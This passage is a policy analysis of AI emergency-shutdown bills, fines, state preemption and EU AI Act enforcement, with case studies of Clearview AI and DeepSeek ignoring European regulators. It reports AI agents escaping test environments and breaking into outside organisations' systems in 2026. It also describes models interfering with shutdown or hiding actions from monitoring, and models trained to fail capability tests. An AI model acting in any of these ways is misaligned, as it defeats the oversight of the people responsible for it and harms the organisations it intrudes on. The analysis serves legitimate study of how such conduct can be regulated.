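A final order would require a written finding with reasons. It would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only by making a new finding on current facts. The developer could challenge it in the federal district court in Washington and then appeal. The court could set the order aside if it was arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful. That standard is deferential, so the government would largely not have to meet the hearing's burden of proof again in court.

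Under this bill, courts could not review a provisional order until a final one followed, except to hear a claim that the statute was unconstitutional. Commerce could still withdraw an order after 18 days, as it did with its letter to Anthropic, and avoid a ruling. It could issue a second provisional order only if circumstances were materially different.

The bill does address other complaints about the June letter. An order would have to describe the danger, state the conditions for lifting the order and identify any fix that would remove the risk. Congress would receive a copy within three days. Section 8 would become the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Commerce might still use an export letter if it could give a different reason, such as a smaller risk to national security.

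The case against Fable 5 might not have met the bill's test. The risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, and help with a cyber weapon counts only if it is "not publicly available". Anthropic could have pointed to its tests in which other public models wrote the same exploit.

Violating an emergency order would cost up to $10 million per violation per day. If the Attorney General showed a violation, a court would have to order compliance without requiring the usual proof of irreparable harm. Anyone who wilfully broke an order, or directed someone else to break it, could face 10 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million.

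### The AI Kill Switch Act

An order to switch off a model works only if the company can carry it out. Representative Ted Lieu's *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, would therefore require companies to maintain the ability to stop a model from running, cut off particular users and shut the whole system down. The Department of Homeland Security would write the detailed rules. Because a sudden shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure, it would also have to consider milder measures, such as slowing a model or moving customers to an earlier version.

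The department could order a company to use these controls only after a "covered incident". Examples include a model interfering with its own shutdown, hiding its actions from monitoring or pursuing a goal its developer did not intend, as some agents did when they escaped from test environments in the summer of 2026. Unintended conduct that causes 10 deaths or $100 million in damage would also count.

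These thresholds for harm are much lower than the FRONTIER Act's, but the FRONTIER Act would let officials act before anything goes wrong. The Kill Switch Act is also poorly suited to deliberate wrongdoing. If a developer released a model meant to help customers build weapons, the model would be doing what its developer intended, so even a deadly attack might not count as a covered incident.

A company that received an order would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider and 60 days to go to the federal appeals court in Washington. It could go to court without waiting for a final order, which the FRONTIER Act would require. Defying an order would cost up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million a day. The bill has no criminal penalties.

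### Fines compared with revenue

None of these maximum fines rises with the size of the company. A developer with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in about $137 million a day, so the FRONTIER Act's top fine of $10 million is about 7% of one day's revenue. A single $1 million fine under a state law equals about ten minutes of revenue.

| Penalty | Maximum | Time needed to earn it at $50 billion a year |
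|---|---|---|
| New York: no disclosure statement | $1,000 a day | Less than a second |
| FRONTIER Act: no registration | $10,000 a day | 6 seconds |
| State laws: first violation | $1 million | 10½ minutes |
| New York and Illinois: later violations | $3 million | 32 minutes |
| FRONTIER Act: defying an emergency order | $10 million a day | 1¾ hours |
| Kill Switch Act: defying an order | $20 million a day | 3½ hours |

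Total revenue overstates the gain from defiance in Becker's inequality, because an order may cover only one of the company's models. If that model brings in 5% of revenue, or about $6.8 million a day, the company would lose money by defying the order, provided the government was sure to collect a $10 million daily fine. If the model brings in 40%, or about $55 million a day, the company could pay either bill's top fine and still have at least $35 million a day left before costs.

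For a company like that, the fine would do little to make an emergency order credible. The threat of prison would do more, because executives would face it personally and couldn't treat it as a business expense. That threat makes the FRONTIER Act's order harder to defy than the Kill Switch Act's, even though the FRONTIER Act's maximum fine is half as large.

The same caps are severe for small companies. For a developer with $100 million in annual revenue, a $10 million fine equals more than five weeks of revenue. A few days of defiance could leave it unable to pay its fines.

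State and federal fines also accumulate differently. The federal text counts each day of a continuing failure as a separate violation, so a developer whose framework was missing for 100 days could owe $100 million. A state would have to persuade a court to divide one failure into many violations, though Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026), which examined the earlier federal draft, suggested that that draft's penalties might be milder than the states' because the state laws do not clearly limit a continuing violation to one fine per day.

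### Developers the texts miss

The FRONTIER Act's upper tiers cover only developers that meet thresholds for both revenue and spending. A laboratory that had spent $20 billion on AI development but had nothing to sell would stay in the lowest tier, where it would need no framework, audit, registration or IVO. The Secretary could still issue an emergency order against it, but would have to learn of the danger without an IVO's referral. The Kill Switch Act would not cover the laboratory either, because it applies only to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI. It also exempts systems offered solely for personal, academic or non-commercial use.

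Neither the state laws nor the FRONTIER Act covers models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. The Under Secretary could raise that threshold but not lower it.

The FRONTIER Act's wording covers foreign developers who make a model available in American commerce. But the bill doesn't specify how officials would serve an order on a company with no American office or collect a fine from it. It also doesn't require app stores, web hosts or cloud providers to cut off a developer who ignores an order. It does, however, bind anyone who knows of the order and acts "in concert or participation" with the developer. The Attorney General might use that clause against an American host that kept serving the model, but the host could reply that it had never dealt with the developer.

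A FRONTIER Act order would cover fine-tuned copies of a model, and later models trained largely on its outputs, but it would bind only the developer, related companies and people acting with them. If the model's weights were open, anyone outside those groups who had already downloaded them could keep using them. The Kill Switch Act covers only companies that provide access through a hosted service or something similar.

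Hawley's bill would act earlier, because it counts an open-source release as deployment and bans deployment until the developer joins the testing programme. But it defines deployment as something a developer does, so it would probably not cover a person who merely reposted the file.

These laws and bills are weakest against a developer who hides a training run. The FRONTIER Act's duties begin when training starts, but officials would mostly depend on the developer to tell them it has started. The Act would not give the Under Secretary subpoena power or require cloud providers and chip sellers to report large training runs. Lieu's bill provides for subpoenas and investigations abroad. Hawley's bill would only ask the Energy Secretary to propose ways of monitoring AI hardware and cloud computing.

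A large developer that hid a model for a year would owe $3.65 million for failing to register, less than 0.4% of the spending that qualifies a developer as large. It could also owe up to $1 million a day for the missing framework, but officials would have to find the model first. Employees might be their best source of information. California protects safety staff who report catastrophic dangers, and the Great American AI Act would have protected whistleblowers at AI companies nationwide. The FRONTIER Act has no such protection.

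### Overriding state law

Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing their own requirements on developers for catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as targets. States could still protect children, apply general laws and regulate how businesses use AI.

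The section also covers any state rule that requires certification before a model is released, if the rule concerns catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act would therefore bar states from adopting such a requirement, though the Act does not impose one itself.

Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the sponsors want to replace differing state rules with one national standard. There is a good case for this, because a catastrophe would affect more than one state and a federal department can draw on classified intelligence. The bill also has stronger penalties than the state laws and would let state attorneys general sue under the federal rules.

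The argument that state laws create a patchwork of rules is weaker for these laws. Latham & Watkins, which advises companies on compliance, thinks developers ready for California and New York will need only modest adjustments for Illinois, apart from the audit it requires. California's emergency office can already accept compliance with equivalent federal rules on incident reports, and Illinois has a similar arrangement. Congress could therefore reduce duplication without overriding the states.

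Timing is a more serious objection. The ban on state enforcement would take effect immediately, but large developers would have up to a year to publish a federal framework and arrange an audit. During that time, California could no longer enforce its own framework rule. The bill also has no provision restoring state powers if a court strikes down the federal duties.

The June draft would have overridden a wider range of state laws on AI development, but only for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The FRONTIER Act's preemption is narrower but permanent. Permanent preemption is risky when the technology changes this quickly, because states could not respond if federal rules became outdated or a later administration stopped enforcing them.

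In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a much broader override, a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, from a budget bill. The privacy group EPIC argues that no president or agency can erase these laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026). If EPIC is right, companies that want the state laws gone need an act of Congress, which gives them a reason to accept federal duties in exchange.

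### Where the bills stand

Hawley's bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee in September 2025. H.R. 9925 went to two House committees on the day it was introduced, with no further action recorded by 9 September (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). That month, some House Democrats asked the Speaker to delay a recess until Congress passed AI safeguards (CBS News, *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*, 2026).

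Any of the three bills that has not passed when the current Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) sees more appetite for strict regulation among the incoming members. But the Trump administration prefers light regulation, and Londono expects that Congress would have to override a presidential veto to enact any bill.

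## The EU AI Act's power to withdraw a model

The two House bills would create an emergency power over AI models, but the European Union already has one. Since 2 August 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) has allowed the European Commission, the EU's executive, to make a company take a general-purpose model off the European market. The Act requires AI systems for certain sensitive uses, which it calls high-risk, to be assessed before sale. General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, need no certificate, and the Commission supervises them mainly after release.

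### Self-assessment for high-risk systems

An AI system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product that EU law already regulates, such as a medical device, or because its provider intends it for one of eight listed areas, including education and managing workers. The provider is the company that develops the system and puts it on the market. Friedl, writing for the law firm Taylor Wessing, explains that the provider must draw up technical documentation, carry out a "conformity assessment" and sign a declaration that the system meets the Act's requirements. It then attaches the CE mark, the label that toys and electrical goods carry in Europe. Selling a high-risk system without these steps is unlawful, so the rule works much like a licensing requirement.

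In most cases, though, the provider assesses its own system. Within the eight listed areas, only biometric systems, such as face recognition, currently involve an outside assessor, according to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July. Even a biometric provider usually doesn't need one if it follows official technical standards in full. A program that screens job applications could therefore go on sale with a CE mark without anyone outside the company having checked it. For regulated products, the older product law decides who does the assessment.

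Most enforcement comes later, from national market surveillance authorities. If an authority finds that a system is risky and breaks the rules, it gives the provider at most 15 working days to correct the problem. It can then ban, withdraw or recall the system. Withdrawal stops further supply, while a recall also ends use by existing customers. Article 82 lets an authority act against a system that meets every requirement but still presents a risk, so a valid assessment is not a complete defence. Missing paperwork can also lead to removal. The European Commission's *Article 83* page lists the absence of a CE mark, a declaration or a database entry among the faults a provider must correct by a deadline.

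None of these duties applies yet. Technical standards and national authorities were not ready in time, so the Digital Omnibus postponed the rules to 2 December 2027 for the eight listed areas and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

The postponement includes a grace period for systems already on sale. A provider that lawfully sells one unit before the deadline can generally keep selling the same design without an assessment. A company that launches in November 2027 could therefore avoid an assessment that a competitor launching a month later would need. A significant design change ends the exemption, and since most AI products change often, many providers may not keep it for long.

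### Providers who say their system is not high-risk

A system in one of the eight areas is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The provider makes that judgement itself. It must write down its reasons before the system goes on sale and register the system in an EU database. The authorities can ask to see the reasons.

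Article 80 covers providers who wrongly classify a high-risk system as not high-risk. An authority that doubts the classification evaluates the system and, if it is high-risk, orders the provider to comply by a deadline. A provider is subject to a fine if it misses the deadline or if it misclassified the system to avoid the rules. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, though for smaller companies it is whichever is lower.

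A provider who wrongly claimed an exemption in good faith and then complied would probably pay no fine under this article. That is fair to honest companies, but it also makes claiming an exemption low-risk for dishonest ones, since the authority has to prove a motive. The provider's written reasons should help the authority do so, because flimsy reasons are evidence that the provider never believed them.

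The database gives officials a list of exemption claims to check, but only from companies that register. A company that says its product falls outside the eight areas files nothing. Article 80 does not cover that company, so an authority would have to find the product by other means and use its general powers. Authorities also cannot use Article 80 in practice before December 2027, because the rules that define a high-risk system do not apply until then.

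### Powers over general-purpose models

The Act's duties for general-purpose models apply to anyone who places a model on the EU market, free or for payment, wherever they are based, according to guidance from the European Commission. All providers must publish a summary of their training data and have a copyright policy, and most must also keep technical documentation. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American laws, poses "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm. Providers of these models must also evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

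Developers don't need anyone's approval before releasing a model. Many have signed a code of practice that describes how to meet their duties, but Slaughter and May's *The EU AI Act* (2026) points out that following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

The Commission acts through its AI Office and can use the following powers.

| Provision | What the Commission can do | Main condition |
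|---|---|---|
| Article 91 | Demand documents and information | It needs them to assess compliance |
| Article 92 | Test the model, itself or through independent experts | The documents are insufficient, or it is investigating a systemic risk |
| Article 93 | Require fixes, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model | The measure is "necessary and appropriate" |
| Interim order | Keep a model off the market at once | An urgent risk of serious damage and an apparent breach of the Act |
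| Article 101 | Fine the provider | An intentional or negligent breach, or a refusal to cooperate |

Article 93 uses the word "requests", but a provider that ignores one can be fined. Refusing to hand over information is also punishable on its own, as Stan (2026) noted in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* the day after the powers took effect.

The power to test models could help against developers who deceive the regulator. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the European Commission can demand the weights, the source code and every level of access that the provider's own staff have. It can also make the provider switch off logging, so that the provider cannot see what the testers are trying. A developer who had trained a model to fail tests for dangerous abilities would find it much harder to hide this from testers with such access than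 from testers who could only ask a few questions through a public interface. The Commission also chooses the outside experts and must consider their recent contracts with AI companies, whereas under the FRONTIER Act developers would hire their own verifiers.

How well the Commission can use these powers depends on its staff. Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that only 40 people in the office worked on AI safety. A panel of 60 independent scientists supports them and can alert the office to a systemic risk. The office has also opened a secure channel for whistleblowers, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). That should make violations more likely to be detected, particularly those inside a laboratory.

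### How quickly the Commission could remove a model

An ordinary case would be slow. Before the Commission can fine a company, it has to send its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages. Providers also have procedural rights that the Act borrows from general product law (recital 164, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya). These normally include at least 10 working days to respond before the authority takes a measure against them, unless the matter is too urgent to wait.

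In urgent cases, the Commission can issue an interim order before it opens formal proceedings, on a *prima facie* finding, meaning that a breach appears likely on first examination. This order is the EU's nearest equivalent to Lutnick's letter to Anthropic. Lutnick cited a risk to national security and did not accuse Anthropic of any violation. The Commission, by contrast, needs both an urgent danger and an apparent breach of the Act, so a dangerous model would not qualify if its provider had followed every rule.

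The interim order may also be open to legal challenge. It appears in the Commission's procedural regulation, not in Articles 91 to 93 of the Act. The regulation cites two provisions of the Act that let the Commission set detailed arrangements for evaluations and for proceedings that may lead to fines. A company could argue that neither provision lets the Commission give itself a new power to stop a release. The Commission could answer that Article 93 already allows it to restrict a model and that the regulation only lets it act sooner. No court has yet had to decide the question.

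### Fines that rise with turnover

Article 101 allows a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue, the maximum is $1.5 billion. Under the FRONTIER Act, the same company would have to defy an emergency order for 150 days to owe that much.

Even so, a fine of this size might not make the developer withdraw its model. Suppose its main model brings in $4 billion a year from European customers. The maximum fine equals about four and a half months of those sales, so a company that expected to keep selling for a year and be fined only once could gain by refusing to withdraw, though the Commission would presumably fine it again.

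The Commission has further powers over AI systems, such as ChatGPT, that a company builds on its own model. The Digital Omnibus gave the Commission's AI Office responsibility for most of these systems. If a provider disobeys an order about such a system, the office can add penalties of up to 5% of the provider's average daily turnover for each day of delay, or about $6.8 million a day in this example. Article 101 mentions such payments for models but sets no rate.

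The office can also inspect a provider's premises in the EU, copy its records and seal its rooms, with police help if necessary. It has the powers of a market surveillance authority, so as a last resort against a serious risk, it can require online service providers to restrict access to a website. That could work against a provider with no European assets, because only companies inside the EU would need to cooperate.

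For small developers, the €15 million figure is the one that applies, but many would not have the assets to pay a fine that large. A foreign company may also choose not to pay. Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, has left European privacy fines unpaid.

### The summer 2026 incidents

The first test of the new powers involved two companies that had already cooperated with regulators. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had left a test environment and breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three outside organisations.

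Both companies voluntarily gave the Commission documents about the incidents. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing a Euronews report, says the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said in October that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. The requests covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models. On 9 October the scientific panel held a special meeting about loss of control, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel* page.

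*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for further information on how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. Several campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell urged EU leaders to go further, up to removing models from the market and imposing fines. They also argued that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and that the EU needs its own way to check claims about computing power and test results.

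*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report, based on unnamed sources, that the Commission may open formal investigations in December 2026 or January 2027. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had received replies from OpenAI and Anthropic and was assessing them. So far, the Commission has publicly used only its power to demand information.

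### Does the Act cover harm before release?

According to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), the main legal difficulty is that the Act may not apply to a model that escapes during a test. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and the Act's definition of a general-purpose model contains a similar exception. Some lawyers think both incidents fall outside the law because they happened during testing.

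People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Article 55 supports this argument because it requires providers of systemic-risk models to assess and reduce risks that may stem from a model's "development", as well as from its sale and use. The word "development" would add little if the Act ignored everything that happened before release. Under recital 97, however, the duties of model providers should apply once their models are on the market. "Development" might then cover only the past development of a model that the company later released, or further work on one already on sale.

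Whether the exemption applies could therefore differ between companies. It would be hard to rely on if the model that escaped was already available in Europe, because the testing did not come "prior to" release. The case for the exemption looks much stronger if the model was an unreleased prototype.

The article has its own exception for "testing in real world conditions", which the Act does cover. This exception probably does not help the Commission, even though an agent that breaks into another organisation's computers is acting in the real world. The Act defines real-world testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation, and OpenAI's agents were supposed to stay inside the test environment.

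A safer approach would be for the Commission to treat the escapes as evidence about models that are on sale. A company uses many of the same people, security measures and risk assessments for released and unreleased models. If these failed during a test, the Commission could ask whether they are good enough for the models Europeans already use, without having to show that the Act governed the test itself. Its November questions about changes to the companies' risk assessments and security fit this approach.

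Timing could be a further obstacle to fines. OpenAI's breach came to light in July, but the power to fine began on 2 August. The company could object to a penalty for conduct before that date, although that objection would not protect it if the failure continued afterwards.

Even if the Commission wins the legal argument, withdrawal is a poor remedy for this kind of harm. Taking a model off the European market would not stop an American laboratory from testing the same model, or a more capable one, in California. The Commission could instead demand better containment under Article 93, but according to the European Commission's *Article 93* page, it can require measures to reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern. The threat of losing European sales may still persuade a company to improve its security, but it would not influence a developer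 with nothing on sale in Europe. The FRONTIER Act would address the harm more directly, since its emergency orders could restrict development and internal use.

### A representative inside the EU

A regulator also needs someone to send its orders to, so non-EU providers must appoint an authorised representative before offering a general-purpose model in the EU. The representative is a person or company in the EU that acts for the provider under a written mandate. The duty has applied to new general-purpose models since August 2025 and will apply to high-risk systems from December 2027.

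According to Friedl, the representative must check that the provider has prepared its technical documentation and met its other obligations. It must also keep the documents available for ten years, give them to the authorities on request and cooperate with any action they take. Slaughter and May describes these duties as more than those of a mailbox. If the representative believes the provider is breaking the Act, it must end the mandate and tell the authorities why.

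A representative who resigns can alert the AI Office to a problem that outsiders could not see. But the resignation leaves the office without a local contact when it most needs one. The office can then act against the provider for having no representative, and Article 93 allows it to restrict the model if the provider does not appoint another.

Appointing a representative does not bring the provider's money into Europe. The Act does not require the representative to hold assets or insurance to cover the provider's fines, so a small consultancy could represent a very large foreign company. Friedl notes that representatives can face fines for their own failings. That threat looks weaker for general-purpose models, because Article 101 mentions only providers, and the penalty clause that names representatives refers to those for high-risk systems. The duty to appoint a representative helps regulators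 communicate with a provider that wants to stay in the European market, but it gives them little power over one that refuses to appoint anybody.

Article 54(6) exempts a provider from appointing a representative if it releases its model under a free and open-source licence and publishes the weights, along with information about the model's architecture and use. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk. Exempting a university group that publishes a small model is reasonable, since the cost of a representative might stop it from releasing anything in Europe.

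The Act identifies systemic risk mainly by training computation, which can miss capable models. Slaughter and May gives the example of a "student" model distilled from a more powerful "teacher". Under the Commission's guidelines, the teacher's training computation does not count towards the student's total. A foreign developer could therefore publish a capable student model below the threshold and lawfully have no representative in the EU. The Commission can designate such a model as a systemic risk on other grounds, which would end the exemption from having a representative. It could then order the model's withdrawal, but this would not affect copies already downloaded.

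## Clearview AI and DeepSeek: foreign companies that ignored European orders

Companies have already refused orders from Europe's privacy regulators, though the European Commission has not yet ordered any company to withdraw a model under the AI Act. Since 2022, regulators in four EU countries have fined the American company Clearview AI almost €96 million over a facial recognition database that includes Europeans' photographs. Clearview has kept its database running, and there is no sign that it has paid the fines. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek told Italy's regulator that European law did not apply to its chatbot, and Italy banned the service the next day.

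Both cases arose under data protection law, mainly the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The GDPR governs how organisations handle personal data and does not require a safety certificate, so neither company was evading certification. But regulators would have the same difficulty enforcing orders abroad under the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Like the GDPR, the Act applies to companies that have no office in Europe and allows fines linked to their turnover.

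### Clearview's fines

Clearview, a New York company, copies pictures of faces from social media, news sites and other public web pages. Its software converts each face into a numerical code. A police officer can then upload a photograph of a stranger and receive other pictures of the same person, with links to the pages they came from.

The GDPR applies to a foreign company if it monitors the behaviour of people in the EU. According to the Library of Congress' *Face-Recognition Company Clearview AI Fined for Violating EU's General Data Protection Regulation* (2024), the Dutch regulator decided that Clearview was processing biometric data without a legal basis. Other European regulators had already penalised Clearview for similar conduct, and the Dutch regulator treated the company's defiance of those sanctions as a sign that it was acting deliberately.

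| Regulator | Date | Sanction | Clearview's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 2022 | €20 million; order to delete Italians' data | Had neither paid nor deleted the data by April 2025 |
| United Kingdom | May 2022 | £7.5 million; enforcement notice | Appealed; case continuing |
| Greece | 2022 | €20 million | Had not paid by September 2024 |
| France | 2022 | €20 million; compliance order | Had not paid by September 2024 |
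| France | May 2023 | €5.2 million for disobeying the order | No known payment or appeal |
| Netherlands | May 2024 | €30.5 million; four compliance orders | Did not object; no known payment |

The Italian entry comes from Biometric Update's *Italian regulator holds out hopes to collect fine from Clearview AI* (2025). Computable's *AP legt Clearview miljoenenboete op voor illegale gezichtsherkenning* (2024) reported that the French and Greek fines were unpaid. Zerotech Blog's *Clearview fined again in France for failing to comply with privacy orders* (2023) covers the second French penalty. The Dutch regulator threatened Clearview with up to €5.1 million in additional penalties if it disobeyed the regulator's orders. Clearview lost the right to appeal the Dutch decision because it never objected to it, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Netherlands' DPA fines Clearview AI €30.5 million*.

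The Austrian privacy group noyb says Clearview challenged none of the EU decisions. The Austrian regulator also found that the company had acted illegally. Clearview's database kept growing. It held more than 30 billion photographs according to the Dutch decision, and more than 60 billion by October 2025 according to the company.

Clearview says it has no place of business or customers in the EU and does nothing else that would make it subject to the GDPR, according to Claims Journal's *Clearview AI Fined $33.7M by Dutch Data Protection Watchdog* (2024). It called the Dutch decision "unlawful, devoid of due process and [...] unenforceable", according to Tech Monitor. Its argument about offices and customers is weak, because a company can monitor people in a country without having either there. But Clearview has so far been right that the EU fines are unenforceable.

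### Why regulators could not collect

A regulator can normally collect an unpaid fine by seizing the company's property or bank accounts. Clearview says it has no European business, so the regulators would have to collect in the United States. Solomon (2025), a Greek investigative outlet, found that no treaty between EU countries and the United States allows regulators to enforce these fines against American companies. American courts have also traditionally refused to enforce foreign fines, although they often enforce foreign judgments in private disputes.

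The Dutch regulator cannot send a bailiff to New York. It also cannot switch off Clearview's servers, because they are all outside the EU, according to Computable's *AP toont tanden in acties tegen Uber en Clearview* (2024). Italy's regulator had trouble at an earlier stage, and three years after imposing its fine it was still working with the US Federal Trade Commission to notify Clearview officially.

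The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the national regulators, obtained a study titled *Report on extraterritorial enforcement of GDPR* (2024). The board mainly wanted to know what legal options regulators had for collecting fines in the United States. By then, Clearview had owed some of its fines for two years.

Regulators caught Clearview, which openly sells searches of its database, but they had almost no chance of making it pay, so *p* in Becker's inequality was close to zero. The Dutch fine was 50% larger than the Italian one but gave Clearview hardly any more reason to obey.

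In the United States, where courts could take its assets, Clearview did come to court and negotiate. In June 2024 it agreed to settle a group of privacy lawsuits in Illinois, in a deal that lawyers valued at more than $50 million. A federal appeals court threw out the settlement in July 2026, partly because of its "meager" benefits for people outside the states with stronger claims (Law360, *7th Circ. Nixes Clearview AI Privacy Deal Over Class Rift*), so the deal did not bring victims prompt compensation.

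The American litigation also suggests that Clearview could technically have complied in part. Linklaters' *Empty threats?* lists measures for Illinois, including blocking searches of photographs taken there and not extracting facial codes from images whose metadata linked them to the state. The British regulator said similar steps for UK residents would be enough in practice. Clearview could have adopted such filters without shutting down, although they would miss many photographs that carry no information about where they came from.

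### The British appeal

Britain, which kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, is the only European country where Clearview has contested a fine. Clearview appealed to the First-tier Tribunal, which first considered whether the regulator, the Information Commissioner, had any power over the company.

In October 2023 the tribunal ruled for Clearview. It accepted that the law could apply to a company outside Britain, but held that the GDPR's exclusion for activities "outside the scope of Union law" covered a private company serving foreign governments' police and security agencies.

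The Commissioner appealed, and the Upper Tribunal reversed the decision on 6 October 2025. Clearview had argued that regulating its service would interfere with the official work of foreign states and so violate comity, the respect that states owe one another. The judges held that the exclusion covers only activities that EU member states have kept under their own control, so a private company could not rely on it merely because it worked for foreign governments.

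The Upper Tribunal also took a broad view of monitoring in *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc* (2025). It said that automatically collecting and sorting data for possible later profiling can count as monitoring, even if no human is watching. The law can also cover a company whose data processing is related to monitoring by somebody else, so Clearview could not escape it by saying that its software only found photographs and the police did the monitoring.

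Clearview obtained permission to appeal in December 2025, and the Court of Appeal heard the case from 19 to 21 October 2026. *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026) explains the dispute using the written argument of Privacy International, a charity that supports the Commissioner. According to the charity, Clearview must first persuade the court that it does not monitor anyone itself, and then show either that its work is unrelated to its clients' monitoring or that working for foreign states makes it exempt. No judgment had appeared by early December.

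If Clearview loses, the case will return to the First-tier Tribunal, which will decide whether the fine was justified. More than four years after the Commissioner imposed it, the courts have considered only whether he had the power to do so. If the tribunal upholds the fine, he will still have to collect it from an American company.

Clearview has told the Court of Appeal that an order to delete data could end its business (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*). This is hard to reconcile with how it has ignored the EU orders. Clearview may expect to obey a final British judgment, or worry that the judgment would influence courts and customers elsewhere. But companies tend to exaggerate in court how much an order would hurt them, so its claim is only slight evidence that Britain has more power over Clearview than its neighbours do.

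### Pursuing the executives

When the Dutch regulator announced its fine against Clearview in September 2024, its chairman, Aleid Wolfsen, said the regulator would investigate whether it could also fine the company's directors. In his view, directors are liable if they know about a violation and could stop it but choose not to.

The regulator was also examining whether the authorities could arrest directors when they entered the EU. If the law allowed neither measure, it planned to ask for new legislation. It has announced no outcome. It also warned Dutch organisations that using Clearview was illegal and that they risked penalties. It could impose those penalties without help from the United States.

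On 28 October 2025 noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria against Clearview and its managers. The GDPR lets EU countries create criminal penalties for some breaches, and Austria has done so in section 63 of its data protection act. A criminal case would let prosecutors use cross-border procedures that privacy regulators lack, and noyb says executives could face prison, particularly if they travelled to Europe.

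A complaint is only a request for prosecutors to act, and no decision to bring charges has become public. Even then, charges would put pressure only on executives who want to visit Europe. But like the prison terms in the FRONTIER Act, they would target the executives personally. They may be the most serious threat European authorities can make against a company with no European assets.

### DeepSeek in Italy and South Korea

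DeepSeek is a start-up based in Hangzhou, China. Its free chatbot became very popular in January 2025, after the company released a reasoning model called R1. *DeepSeek One Year Later* (Christakis and Raj, 2026) covers the company's dealings with regulators over the next year.

On 28 January, Italy's privacy regulator, the Garante, asked DeepSeek what personal data it collected and whether it stored the data in China. DeepSeek replied the next day that it had not entered the Italian market, had no plans to do so, and was not subject to the GDPR. It had removed its app from Italian app stores, but the Garante found that people in Italy could still use the website. On 30 January, the Garante banned the company from processing their data. The ban was still in force a year later.

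DeepSeek's legal position was even weaker than Clearview's, because it offered its service directly to people in Europe. Every privacy regulator that considered its argument rejected it. The company gradually did some of what they wanted, adding European terms to its privacy policy in February and appointing an EU representative in May, a week after an order from the Greek regulator. But it continued to store Europeans' data in China.

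South Korea's regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, got much more from DeepSeek. The company admitted early on that it had failed to consider Korean law when it launched. On 15 February it suspended downloads of its app in South Korea at the regulator's request. Over the next two months it let users opt out of having their prompts used for training, introduced an age check, published a privacy policy in Korean and stopped sending prompts to another Chinese company. It resumed downloads on 28 April.

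Christakis and Raj suggest three reasons for the difference. The Korean regulator was known for severe penalties, having ordered a the deletion of AI models trained on unlawfully obtained data in a case involving the payments company Kakao Pay. South Korea also had stronger rules on local representatives. And DeepSeek may have valued the Korean market more than any single European country's.

The Kakao Pay case was close to DeepSeek's situation. The regulator fined Kakao Pay, but it ordered Alipay to destroy a model. Alipay is part of Ant Group, which is based in Hangzhou, like DeepSeek. The market explanation also fits DeepSeek's decision to suspend downloads, fix the problems and return, although there is no direct evidence of how much it valued Korean users.

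The Korean and European regulators also asked for different things. Korea's regulator mostly asked for changes to documents, settings and one flow of data. Satisfying European regulators who objected to storage in China might have required DeepSeek to build a separate European service. Christakis and Raj point out that the company reportedly had fewer than 200 employees and was facing investigations in many countries at once, so some of what looked like defiance may have resulted from a lack of staff.

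### What the state must control

The Garante had more success with OpenAI. After it temporarily banned ChatGPT in 2023, OpenAI improved its privacy notices and gave users a way to keep their data out of training, and the service returned within weeks. The ban put pressure on OpenAI because it wanted Italian users, whereas DeepSeek told the regulator that it wasn't interested in the Italian market.

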